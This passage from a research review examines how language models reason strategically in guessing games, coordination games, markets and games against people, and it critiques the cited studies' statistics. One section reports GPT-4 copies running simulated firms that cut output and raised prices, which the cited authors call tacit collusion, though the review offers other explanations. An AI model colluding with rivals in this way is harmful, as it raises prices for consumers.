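| Persona | The role of a game expert | 41 | 0.89 |
| Step by step | Written reasoning | 42 | 1.25 |
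| K-Level Reasoning, K = 2 | Separate simulations of the opponents | 65 | 1.18 |

Players who tie for closest all count as winners, so 20% is not the right benchmark for chance. A K-Level player facing four other K-Level players won 52% of rounds, which implies an average of about 2.6 winners per round. The comparison between methods still holds, and K-Level Reasoning leads clearly. Deeper opening guesses don't explain its lead, since step-by-step prompting opened slightly deeper and won much less often.

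Better forecasts are a more likely reason. Zhang and colleagues compared players' predictions of the average with the actual average for the two methods that make explicit predictions. In their chart, K-Level Reasoning's predictions are closer from the first round and very accurate in the second half of the game. Against directly prompted opponents, the difference is statistically significant in the guessing game (p = 0.003) but not in a second game, an auction for water (p = 0.091).

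In a published example of the prediction-first prompt, the opponents chose 47, 50, 45 and 50 in one round, and the model predicted that they would choose the same numbers in the next. It copied their last choices without reasoning about the opponents or extending a trend, even though the opponents now knew that those numbers were too high.

K-Level Reasoning had an advantage in these matches because GPT-4 was simulating opponents that also ran on GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of rounds won against four programmed opponents, where it did not have this advantage.

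| What the opponents do | Direct | Step by step | Prediction first | K-Level Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 40 | 65 | 87 | 80 | 97 |
| Lower their number steadily | 5 | 6 | 15 | 48 |
| Choose the previous target | 1 | 12 | 6 | 75 |
| Choose the previous target plus noise | 6 | 15 | 14 | 18 |

The directly prompted model probably did so badly in the third row because it also chose the previous target, and nobody wins when all five players pick the same number. K-Level Reasoning went one step further and won three quarters of the rounds. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it infers the opponents' pattern from their past actions.

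The last row casts doubt on that. The noise has a variance of 5, so it typically moves a choice by about two points. While the opponents are still choosing numbers near 40, the best guess is about 30, and none of them comes close to it. A player who had grasped the rule should therefore win most of the early rounds. K-Level Reasoning won 18% overall, and three of the simpler methods won at least as often.

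The simulations can also change a model's play when it doesn't need a prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying scores higher whatever the other player does, so predicting their move doesn't help. Yet two GPT-4 players at K = 1 cooperated in all ten games, while two at K = 3 betrayed each other in all ten. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from prompting the model to look for its best reply.

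### One step more than the opponent

Raising K from 2 to 3 lowered the win rate from 82% to 77% against directly prompted opponents and raised it from 52% to 60% against K = 2 opponents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking one step further than the opponent is best and that two steps can be too many. The theory of the game supports this, but each win rate is based on 100 rounds, so differences of 5 and 8 points could easily be due to chance. In the auction, K = 3 made no difference against directly prompted opponents and extended survival against K = 2 opponents from 6.8 to 8.3 days out of ten.

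When K rose to 3, the average first guess fell from 38.4 to 32.8, which corresponds to an increase from 1.2 to 1.9 steps of reasoning. The paper points out that newspaper readers also averaged 1.9 steps. But the readers chose how far to reason, while the researchers set the number of steps for the model, and its guesses were close to those implied by the one and two steps in the loop.

Reasoning at the wrong depth for the other player can do more harm in a coordination game than in a guessing game, because in a guessing game every extra step moves the guess in the same direction. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose A or B and earn points only if their choices differ. When one agent reasoned one step and the other not at all, they earned all 75 available points. Two agents that both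 reasoned one step earned nothing, because each switched to avoid the choice it expected from the other, and they made the same choice again. An agent that reasoned two steps also earned nothing with a partner that didn't reason about it, when both saw only the last move.

Mu and colleagues solve the problem by estimating the partner's depth of reasoning. Their agent simulates three hypothetical partners, which reason zero, one and two steps, and counts how often each has mispredicted the real partner. In the simpler of two versions, the agent then relies on the hypothetical partner with the fewest errors. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, language models infer an opponent's depth fairly well from clean records of past moves, without hypothetical partners or error counts.

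### Whether newer models still gain

K-Level Reasoning dates from 2024, and nearly all of its evidence comes from GPT-4. Among the models of that time, stronger ones gained more. Averaged over six programmed opponents, the procedure raised the win rate from 13% to 18% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 18% to 35% for GPT-3.5, and from 26% to 65% for GPT-4. On a benchmark of simulated social situations, however, GPT-4o's overall score rose only from 3.51 to 3.59, which was not significant, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 2.98 to 3.52. The procedure also uses many more tokens, about 125,000 per game in the guessing game, compared with 15,000 for a direct prompt.

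Later tests with other games and prompts don't suggest a general gain. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models answered eight questions about firms choosing where to locate in a market. A prompt that made the model commit to its premises first raised the average score of GPT-4.1-mini by 0.21 but lowered that of GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, by 0.63. A prompt that separated stating principles from applying them lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.40 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.31. A scaffold built for GPT-4 may therefore hinder a model that already deliberates before it answers.

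Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read. In each round, both players choose between two options. The seeker earns a point if the choices match, and the hider earns one if they differ. Against a program that models how the other player learns, prompting GPT-5.4 to write down a prediction and a best reply before acting raised its score over 50 rounds by 9.0 points as hider. The gain as seeker was only 1.7 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.4 played these matches with reasoning switched off, so the result doesn't show whether the prompt would help a model that is already reasoning.

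The same researchers then tested forecasting separately from acting on a forecast. On 54 decisions from recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate what the opponent expected, and 96.3% when the prompt contained the opponent's true belief. In a larger set of matches, its estimates of opponents' beliefs were less accurate than always answering 50%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the true belief nearly gives away the answer, since a simple rule can turn it into a move. Even so, GPT-5.4 evidently had more trouble working out what the opponent believed than acting on it.

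Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, seem to find the opposite problem in three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained simple classifiers to decode a model's beliefs about its opponent from its internal activity. The decoded beliefs were usually more accurate than the model's answers when asked about the opponent, and acting optimally on them would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. But putting these beliefs into the prompt did not consistently improve play. This is compatible with the GPT-5.4 result, because the three models are smaller and the beliefs were their own estimates, not the truth. The decoded beliefs also gave too much weight to the first and most recent moves, a bias that matters when the order of past events carries no information.

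### Fifty agents deciding whether to join

Order is what Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, manipulate. (They are a different team from the one behind *HumanStudy-Bench*.) Fifty agents run on GPT-5 decide in each of six rounds whether to join a project. An agent who joins earns

own value + β × number of participants − price,

and an agent who stays out earns nothing. The agents' own values run from 0 to 49, and β, the strength of dependence on others, is 0.25 (weak) or 0.75 (strong).

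With weak dependence and a price of 42.49, the agent with value 49 gains by joining even alone. If agents join in descending order of value, the agent with value 40 would be the tenth participant and would earn 40 + 2.5 − 42.49 = 0.01. The next agent would lose 0.74, so exactly ten join in equilibrium. The researchers chose six prices with equilibrium turnouts of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and presented the same six in different orders. Because the calculation doesn't depend on earlier rounds, agents who reason their way to the equilibrium should do equally well in every order.

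Each agent forecasts the turnout before it decides. The deviation measure is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and equilibrium, over 50 agents and six prices:

deviation = √[ Σ (forecast − equilibrium)² / 300 ].

The 2026 paper writes this formula with actual turnout, but *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team with the same figures, uses the forecasts. The paper's regression statistics are also more consistent with 300 forecasts than with six turnouts. For comparison, an agent that ignored the price and always forecast 25 would score 17.1.

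| Dependence | Order of prices | Last round only | Up to three rounds | Up to six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (6.7 without history) | Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| | Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| | Converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| | Diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Strong (14.0 without history) | Falling | 17.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| | Rising | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| | Converging | 18.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
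| | Diverging | 18.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

Agents in the "last round only" column saw the previous round's turnout, although the 2026 paper labels the column as zero rounds of history. The software announces that turnout in every round, and the order of prices could not have mattered if agents had seen nothing of the past. The figures without history come from separate one-shot games.

### Did the agents extend a trend?

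Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly extrapolate from past prices. A longer history brings forecasts much closer to equilibrium when prices rise or fall steadily, but they write that this benefit largely disappears when prices jump up and down.

That claim holds for only one of the two jumping orders. The paper's appendix classifies both converging and diverging prices as jump sequences, but the main text takes its figures for jumping prices from the converging order. With converging prices, deviation with the full history is 6.5 under weak dependence and 13.9 under strong dependence, almost the same as without any history. With diverging prices, the full history reduces deviation substantially, to 4.3 and 9.1 respectively.

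The diverging order is the converging order reversed. Under weak dependence, the converging prices are 49.99, 12.49, 42.49, 19.99, 34.99, 27.49. Both orders have jumps of the same sizes and neither has a steady trend, so the lack of a trend can't explain why history helped so much more in one than in the other.

The timing of the largest jump might explain the difference between the two orders. In the converging order, it comes first, when equilibrium turnout goes from 0 to 50 and the agents have seen only one outcome. In the diverging order, it comes last, after five outcomes. Agents who were gradually learning how turnout responds to price would do badly in the converging order and well in the diverging one. A few early mistakes can produce a high score, since one round in which every agent missed by 34 would give a deviation of 13.9 by itself. Separate results for each round would show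 whether the agents were still making large errors at the end.

The experiment rules out agents that compute the equilibrium from the current price alone. It doesn't establish that the agents extend trends, because the order of examples would also affect any agent that learns from them.

Results for Qwen3-Plus, the other model in the study, support the same reading under weak dependence. Its deviation with the full history was 10.6 for diverging prices and 10.4 for rising ones, compared with 14.4 for converging prices. Under strong dependence, both jumping orders ended near 15.5, which fits the original claim better.

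### Strong dependence makes each step shorter

Liu and colleagues also take the larger deviations under strong dependence as a sign that the agents' reasoning breaks down, but the arithmetic of the game is a simpler explanation. If all agents expect a turnout 20 too high, the turnout they produce is too high by only 20β, which is 5 under weak dependence and 15 under strong dependence. Each further step of reasoning multiplies the error by β again, as each step in a beauty contest multiplies the guess by p.

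Starting from a naive forecast of 25, k steps therefore reduce the deviation to 17.1 × βᵏ. The one-shot deviations of 6.7 and 14.0 both correspond to about 0.7 steps. This estimate is rough because the measure also counts disagreement among the agents. The forecasts' response to price gives a second estimate. In equilibrium, turnout falls by 10 from each price to the next higher one. The forecasts fell by 8.3 under weak dependence and 3.9 under strong dependence, which corresponds to 1.3 and 1.7 steps. The agents did not reason less deeply by either estimate when they depended more on each other.

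The same arithmetic fits the team's small pilot, *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which used six agents run on Qwen models. When the price stayed fixed, forecasts approached the equilibrium within about three rounds under weak dependence, at least where most agents should attend, but not under strong dependence. If agents expected each turnout to match the last, their error would shrink each round to a quarter of its previous size under weak dependence and to three quarters under strong dependence. They would therefore get close to equilibrium quickly under weak dependence and slowly under strong dependence, without reasoning about the other agents.

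### When the past is worth using

The equilibrium turnout is the right forecast only if the other agents behave as the equilibrium assumes. GPT-5's one-shot forecasts were too low at low prices and too high at high ones, so an agent facing 49 copies of GPT-5 had good reason to expect turnout to differ from the equilibrium, and past turnout was its best evidence of the difference. Suppose dependence is strong and the price is one at which all 50 should join. If the others each expect 30 participants, only 35 of the 50 will find joining worthwhile. An agent who forecasts 35 has predicted its opponents well, but the deviation measure records an error of 15. Comparing forecasts with actual turnout would measure prediction more fairly.

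Agents may also have needed past outcomes to fill in missing information. Computing the equilibrium requires knowing how the other agents' values are distributed. The theory assumes that everyone knows this, but the paper lists only an agent's own value, prices and past payoffs as the information it works from. If the prompts left out the distribution, an agent could learn how many people join at a given price only by observing what happened in the past.

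Changing the order of prices would better separate trend-following from learning about others. For example, suppose turnouts are 50, 40, 30 and 20 at four rising prices, and the price then returns to its lowest level. An agent that extends the series would forecast 10, while one that has learned how the others respond to price would forecast 50.

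## People playing against language models

The experiments so far mostly had language models guess against people described in a prompt or against recorded human guesses. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) instead paid people to play a beauty contest against two language models, and compared each person's guess with the one they made against other people.

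Seventy-two students took part in April 2024, in four sessions. Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited mainly from quantitative subjects and avoided the economics department, and only five of the students had come across a game like this before. Everyone did the tasks in the same order:

1. A series of games against other students in the session, including six versions of the beauty contest. Three of them matter here: a three-player game with p = 2/3, and two-player games with p = 2/3 and p = 1/2.
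2. Predictions of what the other 17 students in the session had chosen.
3. The three-player game with p = 2/3 again, this time against ChatGPT and Claude.
4. Two games in which the screen showed the opponents' numbers before the student chose.

The winner of each game got £3, and players who tied split the prize. The students saw no results until the end, when they took home £17 on average, including £5 for turning up.

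### Lower guesses and more zeros

In the three-player game, the students' mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average. About 38% guessed higher, by 7.3 points on average, and the rest guessed the same number both times. Three students (4.2%) chose 0 against people, and 11 (15.3%) did so against the models.

Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute most of the fall to these zeros. That seems a little overstated, since the means without the zeros are 30.5 and 27.2, which still leaves about half of the gap.

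A student counted as a strong reasoner if she chose 0 in at least one two-player game (where 0 can never lose), won when she could see eight opponents' numbers, and made a choice in the two-player game that fitted her own predictions. The twelve students who met all three criteria were a sixth of the sample but made about a third of the choices of 0 against the models.

The evidence that strong reasoners react more is weak. The difference between them and the rest is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066), and the paper's counts are inconsistent. Its percentages imply that four strong reasoners chose 0, while its summary of their explanations includes six. The effect is still plausible, because a student who can't get past two steps will guess about 22 however clever she thinks her opponents are, while one who can see the whole argument can adjust her guess.

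The order of the games could also have lowered the guesses against the models. The game against people always came first, and people's guesses tend to fall when they repeat the game, even without feedback. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game was the first decision. Without that session, the gap in means shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer significant (p = 0.153). The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is borderline (p = 0.066). Having half of the students play the models first would have controlled for order.

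The stakes also differed. According to the instructions, the experimenters paid for two of the first task's eight decisions, drawn at random, so the game against people had about a one in four chance of counting toward a student's pay. The game against the models always counted, which gave students more reason to think hard about it. The instructions also called the opponents "advanced" language models, and that word alone may have led students to guess low.

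### The reasons people gave

After the game against the models, the students explained their choice in their own words. Of the 11 who chose 0, six said that the models could reason their way to 0 or were familiar with such problems. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0, so that all three players would share the prize.

It is odd to expect cooperation here, because the total prize is £3 however many players share it. Any common number would also produce a three-way tie, but 0 is the only whole number from which no player gains by moving. If all three agreed on 25, one of them could choose 24 and win the whole prize. Even if all three chose 1, a player who switched to 0 would win with p = 2/3. The students who hoped for cooperation had therefore also partly recognized the equilibrium.

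The finding in the paper's title, that people expect rationality and cooperation from language models, is based on these ten explanations. Many of the other students may have expected something different, especially the 38% who guessed higher against the models than against people.

A separate experiment supports the idea that people respond to how well they think an opponent reasons. Bayer and Renou (2024), in *Interacting with Man or Machine*, gave people logic problems that they could solve only by drawing inferences from a partner's behavior. People did worse with an AI partner than with a human one on simple problems and better on hard ones. Further sessions with human experts as partners showed that the difference came from knowing that the partner reasoned correctly, not from the partner being a machine. Barak and Costa-Gomes did not test human experts as opponents, so their students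 might have guessed just as low against two game theorists.

### What the models chose

Barak and Costa-Gomes had collected the models' answers two months earlier, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Both chose 50.

That is a level-0 guess, and the models' explanations showed no deeper reasoning. Claude 2 calculated that the target would be about 67 if everyone chose 100, and about 44 if it chose 0 and the others chose 100. It then settled on 50 as a balance. GPT-3.5 called the problem the "centipede game", which is a different game, and argued that numbers near the middle would keep the target high. The prompt told the models only that they had two anonymous opponents, so they weren't reacting to a human player.

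The best guess against two players at 50 has to allow for its own effect on the average. The number x that hits the target exactly satisfies

x = 2/3 × (50 + 50 + x)/3,

which gives 7x = 200 and x = 28.6. The students' average guess against people, 29, would have been almost perfect against the models. Their actual average of 23 was further off, and those who chose 0 overshot by nearly 29 points.

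Yet choosing 0 did not reduce their winnings. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the target is 22.2. The student misses it by 22.2 and the models by 27.8, so the student wins the full £3. Any whole number from 0 to 49 wins in the same way, which means a student could be completely wrong about the models and still collect the prize.

In a three-player game with p = 2/3, a person who chooses 0 against two models wins outright only if the models give similar answers, with the higher number less than 1.25 times the lower one. The table shows what a choice of 0 would earn against other pairs of guesses.

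| The two models' guesses | Earnings from choosing 0 | Whole numbers that win the full £3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | £3 | 0 to 49 |
| 22 and 50 | Nothing | 19 to 21 |
| 21 and 21 | £3 | 0 to 20 |
| 0 and 21 | £1.50 | 1 to 16 |
| 0 and 0 | £1 | None |

A student who was sure that the two models would give identical answers had good reason to choose 0, even without believing the models were rational. Against any matching pair, 0 either wins or shares the prize, while every higher number loses to some pair. But against three matching opponents, 0 only ties, and against four or more it loses unless they also choose 0.

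### Each side guessing about the other

Language models learn how people play beauty contests almost entirely from games between people. But people guess differently when they know they are playing against a model, so data from those games don't accurately show how people play against one.

The students' guesses allow a rough estimate of the size of the error. Against a large group that averages 29, the best reply is about 19. If the same people averaged 23 because they knew a model was playing, the best reply would be about 15. When told they were playing humans, the models in Kim's experiment mostly guessed around 20, which is close to the best reply to people who think all the players are human. Kim didn't tell the models whether the humans knew a model was playing.

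New data from games between people and models would help only for a while. If a model trained on it learned to guess 15, people who found out would have a reason to guess lower, and the next model would do better by guessing lower still. This is the repeated beauty contest with a new model in place of each new round, and the feedback arrives slowly and unevenly. A student in 2024 had no way of knowing that GPT-3.5 would choose 50, and someone who learned it from that experiment would be badly misinformed about the models of 2026.

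*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports that leading models also form different expectations about human and artificial opponents when the task does not determine how deeply they should reason. When people and models play each other, both sides are then responding to the type of opponent they face, and the beliefs they associate with that type may not be ones the opponent holds.

How people play against a language model depends on whether they know they are facing one. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for one of two players. People played differently when they knew ChatGPT was deciding. When they knew only that it might be, they played much as they did with a human, even though they expected others to delegate decisions to it often. Data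 from games between people may therefore still be a fair guide for a model that plays undisclosed, though it is hard to recommend keeping a model's involvement hidden.

### Whether the expectations fit newer models

No published experiment seems to have repeated the beauty contest with people facing newer models. When other papers cite the result, readers can easily miss how old the original two models are. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), for example, includes the result in a table of studies comparing people and language models but lists the model as unspecified.

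The closest evidence is about how the models themselves guess. In October 2025, 13 of the 28 models that Kim tested, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median guess of 0 against other AI models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 50. Against people, most of the 13 guessed around 20. A student who expects a model to reason its way to 0 is therefore much more accurate than in 2024, provided the model thinks it is playing other AI models.

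Nobody has reported what the newer models do in the three-player game, where each would face one person and one other model. If both models chose 0, the student would have to choose 0 to get anything. If both chose 21, she could win with any number up to 20. If one chose 0 and the other 21, choosing 0 would win her only half of the prize. The expectation that models choose 0 fits the newer models better, but choosing 0 is now riskier for her than it was against two models that both chose 50.

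People don't always change how they play when they face a language model. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three tournaments of a version of the Colonel Blotto game in late 2025. Each player spreads 100 campaign trips over nine states, the player with more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. About 205 people competed first among themselves, then with a few strategies from language models added, and finally against an equal number of model strategies. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

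The participants could submit a different plan for each tournament, but their plans hardly changed. The most common type, with more than 11 trips to exactly five states, made up 55% of human entries in the first tournament and 48% in the last. People still beat the models and took all of the top ten places in every tournament. The models split their trips almost evenly more often than people did (27% of entries compared with 7% in the last tournament).

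Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their plans on the rules of the game and treated the models much like human competitors. Another possible reason people did not change their plans is that the most popular one was already a good reply to the models' most common mistake, since concentrating on five states beats an even split by five states to four. The entrants were also volunteers playing for signed books and a lunch, which gave them little incentive to work out three separate plans.

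The evidence on cooperation is more mixed. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people rated AI as less cooperative and less trustworthy than humans, the opposite of what the four students in the beauty contest expected. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when ChatGPT decided for the other player and 56% when a human did. In a trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a human. The money went to a real person whether ChatGPT or a human made the decision.

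Distrusting a newer model can cost people money. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of the game continuing after each round. Without chat, the model opened by cooperating in at least 98% of games, while only 50 to 65% of people did. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people in this condition followed a strategy of never cooperating.

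Each player earned 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. A player who betrayed a cooperator earned 37. The model mostly played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. Over an average game of five rounds, a player who always cooperated against tit for tat would earn 150 points, and one who never cooperated would earn 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. At 8 pence a point, the 45-point difference is worth £3.60, which is more than the prize in the beauty contest.

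A single chat before the game raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. When they could chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with another person, and more of them did so unconditionally. Anwar and Georgalos didn't test pairs of people without chat, so their experiment can't show whether cooperation without chat was low because people distrusted the model or because they were cautious, as they would be with any stranger.

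## Market games and what guessing-game depth predicts in deployment

A firm that lets a language model set output, trade or bid wants to know beforehand how the model will do against rivals. The model's depth of reasoning in a guessing game might predict this, but nobody seems to have measured the same models in both a guessing game and a market. Georganas and colleagues found that people's depth in one family of games did not carry over to another, so a model's depth in guessing games may not predict how it does in markets.

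### Choosing how much to produce

In a Cournot game, firms that sell the same product each choose a quantity, and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 15 minus total output. If the rival produces y, a firm that produces x earns x(15 − x − y), which is highest at

x = (15 − y)/2.

A firm that expects no competition produces 7.5. The best reply to 7.5 is 3.75, and the best reply to 3.75 is 5.63. The next two are 4.69 and 5.16, so the replies approach 5. When both firms produce 5, neither gains by changing its output, and each earns 25.

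A firm does best to produce less when its rival produces more, the reverse of the beauty contest. Each step of reasoning therefore puts the firm's output on the other side of the equilibrium, half as far away. A firm that assumes its rival reasons perfectly produces 5, which is too much if the rival produces 7.5 and too little if the rival produces 3.75.

Both firms can also earn more than they do in equilibrium. If each produces 3.75, each earns 28.1. Either could then switch to 5.63 and earn 31.6, leaving its rival with 21.1, so restricting output makes sense only if the game continues and the rival can retaliate. Since 3.75 is also the level-1 output, a level-k estimate would classify a firm that restricts output on purpose as a shallow reasoner.

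### GPT-4 as a firm

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their unit costs. The models saw their own past decisions, costs and profits, along with total output and prices, but not the formulas behind them.

Against a program that always played the equilibrium, GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 periods on average. GPT-4o did so in two of three runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. Against a program that best-replied to the previous period, GPT-4 brought the average price to within 1% of the equilibrium price in every run.

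By contrast, in nine runs of 300 periods, two copies of GPT-4 sometimes produced only half of the equilibrium output, and average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium. Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion, meaning that the firms restrict output without an agreement. They argue that GPT-4 could have optimized, since it had done so against the programs and kept making nearly optimal investments. They also calculate that two best-replying firms would have returned to equilibrium from any point in about three rounds.

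The result of that last calculation depends more on the demand curve than on GPT-4. In their game, price is inversely proportional to total output, so the firms' combined revenue is constant. With their settings, two identical firms produce 50 units each in equilibrium. If both drop to 25, the best reply is 45.7, and the best reply to 45.7 is 49.9. Best replies would therefore return the firms to equilibrium almost at once, whatever had led the models to produce less. In this range, the best reply rises slightly with the rival's output, unlike in the textbook example.

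The same demand curve makes restraint unusually profitable. Halving both outputs leaves revenue unchanged and halves production costs, which raises each firm's profit from 20 to 32.5 after investment. If two copies happened to cut output at the same time, their profits would rise, and they might learn to produce less without reasoning about retaliation. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from deliberate restraint.

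Depth doesn't explain the results in a larger market either. Five copies of GPT-4 ran firms with equilibrium market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5%, and average prices were 12 to 32% above equilibrium in three runs. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium output, while the smallest produced more and earned more than twice its equilibrium profit. Since all five used the same model, their behavior differed because of their positions in the market. When the two largest firms switched to best replies, prices fell almost to equilibrium.

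### One round or many

The prompt can determine whether a model competes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro agents play the two-firm game with a price of 15 minus total output, and a bidding game for a shared resource. When told to maximize profit in the current round only, the agents best-replied and reached the equilibrium. When told to maximize total profit over several rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their initial choices.

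When encouraged to cooperate, the models competed less. In the Cournot example, both firms opened at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The researchers then forced the opponent to raise its output to 5.63, and the model responded with 5, which could be a punishment or a return to equilibrium. It went back to 3.75 after the opponent cut its output sharply. As the game neared its end, the model raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the tenth.

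If a selfish player reasons backward from a known last round and expects its rival to do the same, it has no reason to cooperate in any round. Here, reasoning further ahead would have lowered both firms' profits.

Much of the cooperation comes from the prompt. In the version printed for the bidding game, Yao and colleagues tell the agents that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and recommend signaling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. Gemini could evidently carry out this plan, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have thought of it. The paper also presents individual runs without success rates. With more than two agents, play became erratic when the agents saw only the total, although a firm needs only the total to work out its profit.

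High prices can also come from poor trading. Struski, Swistak and colleagues tested this in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) with a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when the offers meet. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, all copies of one model, each knew only their own limit price. In theory, six trades should take place at about $2.00. The table compares each model's fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs, with a human experiment from 1962.

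| Traders | Trades | Mean price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to equilibrium. GPT-5.4 missed many profitable trades because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent instead of accepting a price. Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion when models don't reliably reach the competitive price. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the Cournot equilibrium when its prompt included the profit formula, but it did badly in this market, where it had to discover the price by trading.

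### Agents that forecast and best-reply

A theoretical result suggests that these difficulties might fade with experience. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) considers an agent with a list of strategies its opponent might be following and a probability for each. After every round, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws one strategy at random according to them, and plays the best reply to it.

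Replying to a single draw earns less than weighing all the possibilities. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the chance that two separate draws would differ, which is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 if one strategy has a probability of 90% and another 10%. The loss disappears as the evidence comes to favor one strategy, or several that call for the same reply. Kang proves that play then stays within any chosen distance of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game from some round onward.

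The proof requires that the opponent's true strategy be on the list from the start and that the history of play rule out any wrong strategy that would call for a different reply. The players must see one another's actions, the game must have no fixed end, and certain games, such as rock-paper-scissors, don't qualify. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

The theorem also does not specify which equilibrium the players reach. In an infinitely repeated Cournot game, restricting output under threat of retaliation can be an equilibrium, and so can producing the competitive amount every round, so the theorem is compatible with high prices. Kang shows separately that agents who look only one round ahead approach the single-round equilibrium, which in a Cournot market is the competitive outcome.

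The simulations paired copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game of rival sales promotions. Each game ran for at least 200 rounds and was repeated 20 times. When prompted to predict the opponent's next move and then reply, the models played equilibrium actions throughout rounds 190 to 200 in all five games. But this prompt never produced the cooperative pattern described in a second version of the prompt, while the full procedure produced it at least 99.5% of the time. When the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, the full procedure still produced the pattern 73 to 79% of the time.

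These simulations gave the agents a lot of help. The prompt listed the possible strategies and encouraged each agent to expect the cooperative one, and software found the best reply by simulating future rounds. Rivals in a real market may follow strategies that the prompt doesn't list. We also can't assume that agents will forecast their rivals' behavior well, because GPT-5.4 judged its opponents' beliefs poorly in hide-and-seek.

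### Asset prices as a beauty contest

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, point out that a well-known family of market experiments consists of repeated beauty contests. Six players forecast a price for 50 periods and earn more for accurate forecasts, and the price depends on their average forecast. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, the rule is

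price = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

The price equals the forecast only at 60, the asset's fundamental value (the value of its future dividends). If the players expect 200, the price is 193. Each step of reasoning closes less than 5% of the remaining gap to 60, so it takes about 14 steps to halve it. A player who reasons two steps deep will therefore forecast nearly what she thinks the others expect, and her forecast depends far more on her starting belief than on her depth of reasoning.

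Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a market where higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more. In this market, an average forecast of 70 produces a price of 50.5, so a player who next forecasts the midpoint lands almost exactly on the equilibrium of 60. In the market where higher forecasts raise the price, the same average produces a price of 69.5, so forecasting the midpoint barely changes the forecast. The models, like people, converged quickly when higher forecasts lowered the price and slowly when they raised it.

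Saxena and colleagues ran 15 models in the upward market, using six copies of a model at a time. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Other models, including Qwen3-14B and o3-mini, produced bubbles in every run, with prices many times higher than 60. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

o3 was one of the models that always produced bubbles, with an average peak of about 810, although its median guess against other AI models in Kim's guessing game was 0. Its guesses did not predict its behavior in the market, but the two results are not strictly contradictory. Everyone's forecasts can also be correct if the price's distance from 60 grows by 5% a period, until the price hits a ceiling that the players don't know about. Most of o3's bubbles did not grow demonstrably faster than that. When asked, o3 also recognized the experiment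 and its main result, so it may have expected a bubble.

### Do deeper agents exploit shallower ones?

In guessing games, GPT-4 with simulated opponents won most rounds against GPT-4 without them, which is direct evidence that simulating opponents can help. The evidence from markets is more limited, and it suggests that adjustment matters more than depth of reasoning.

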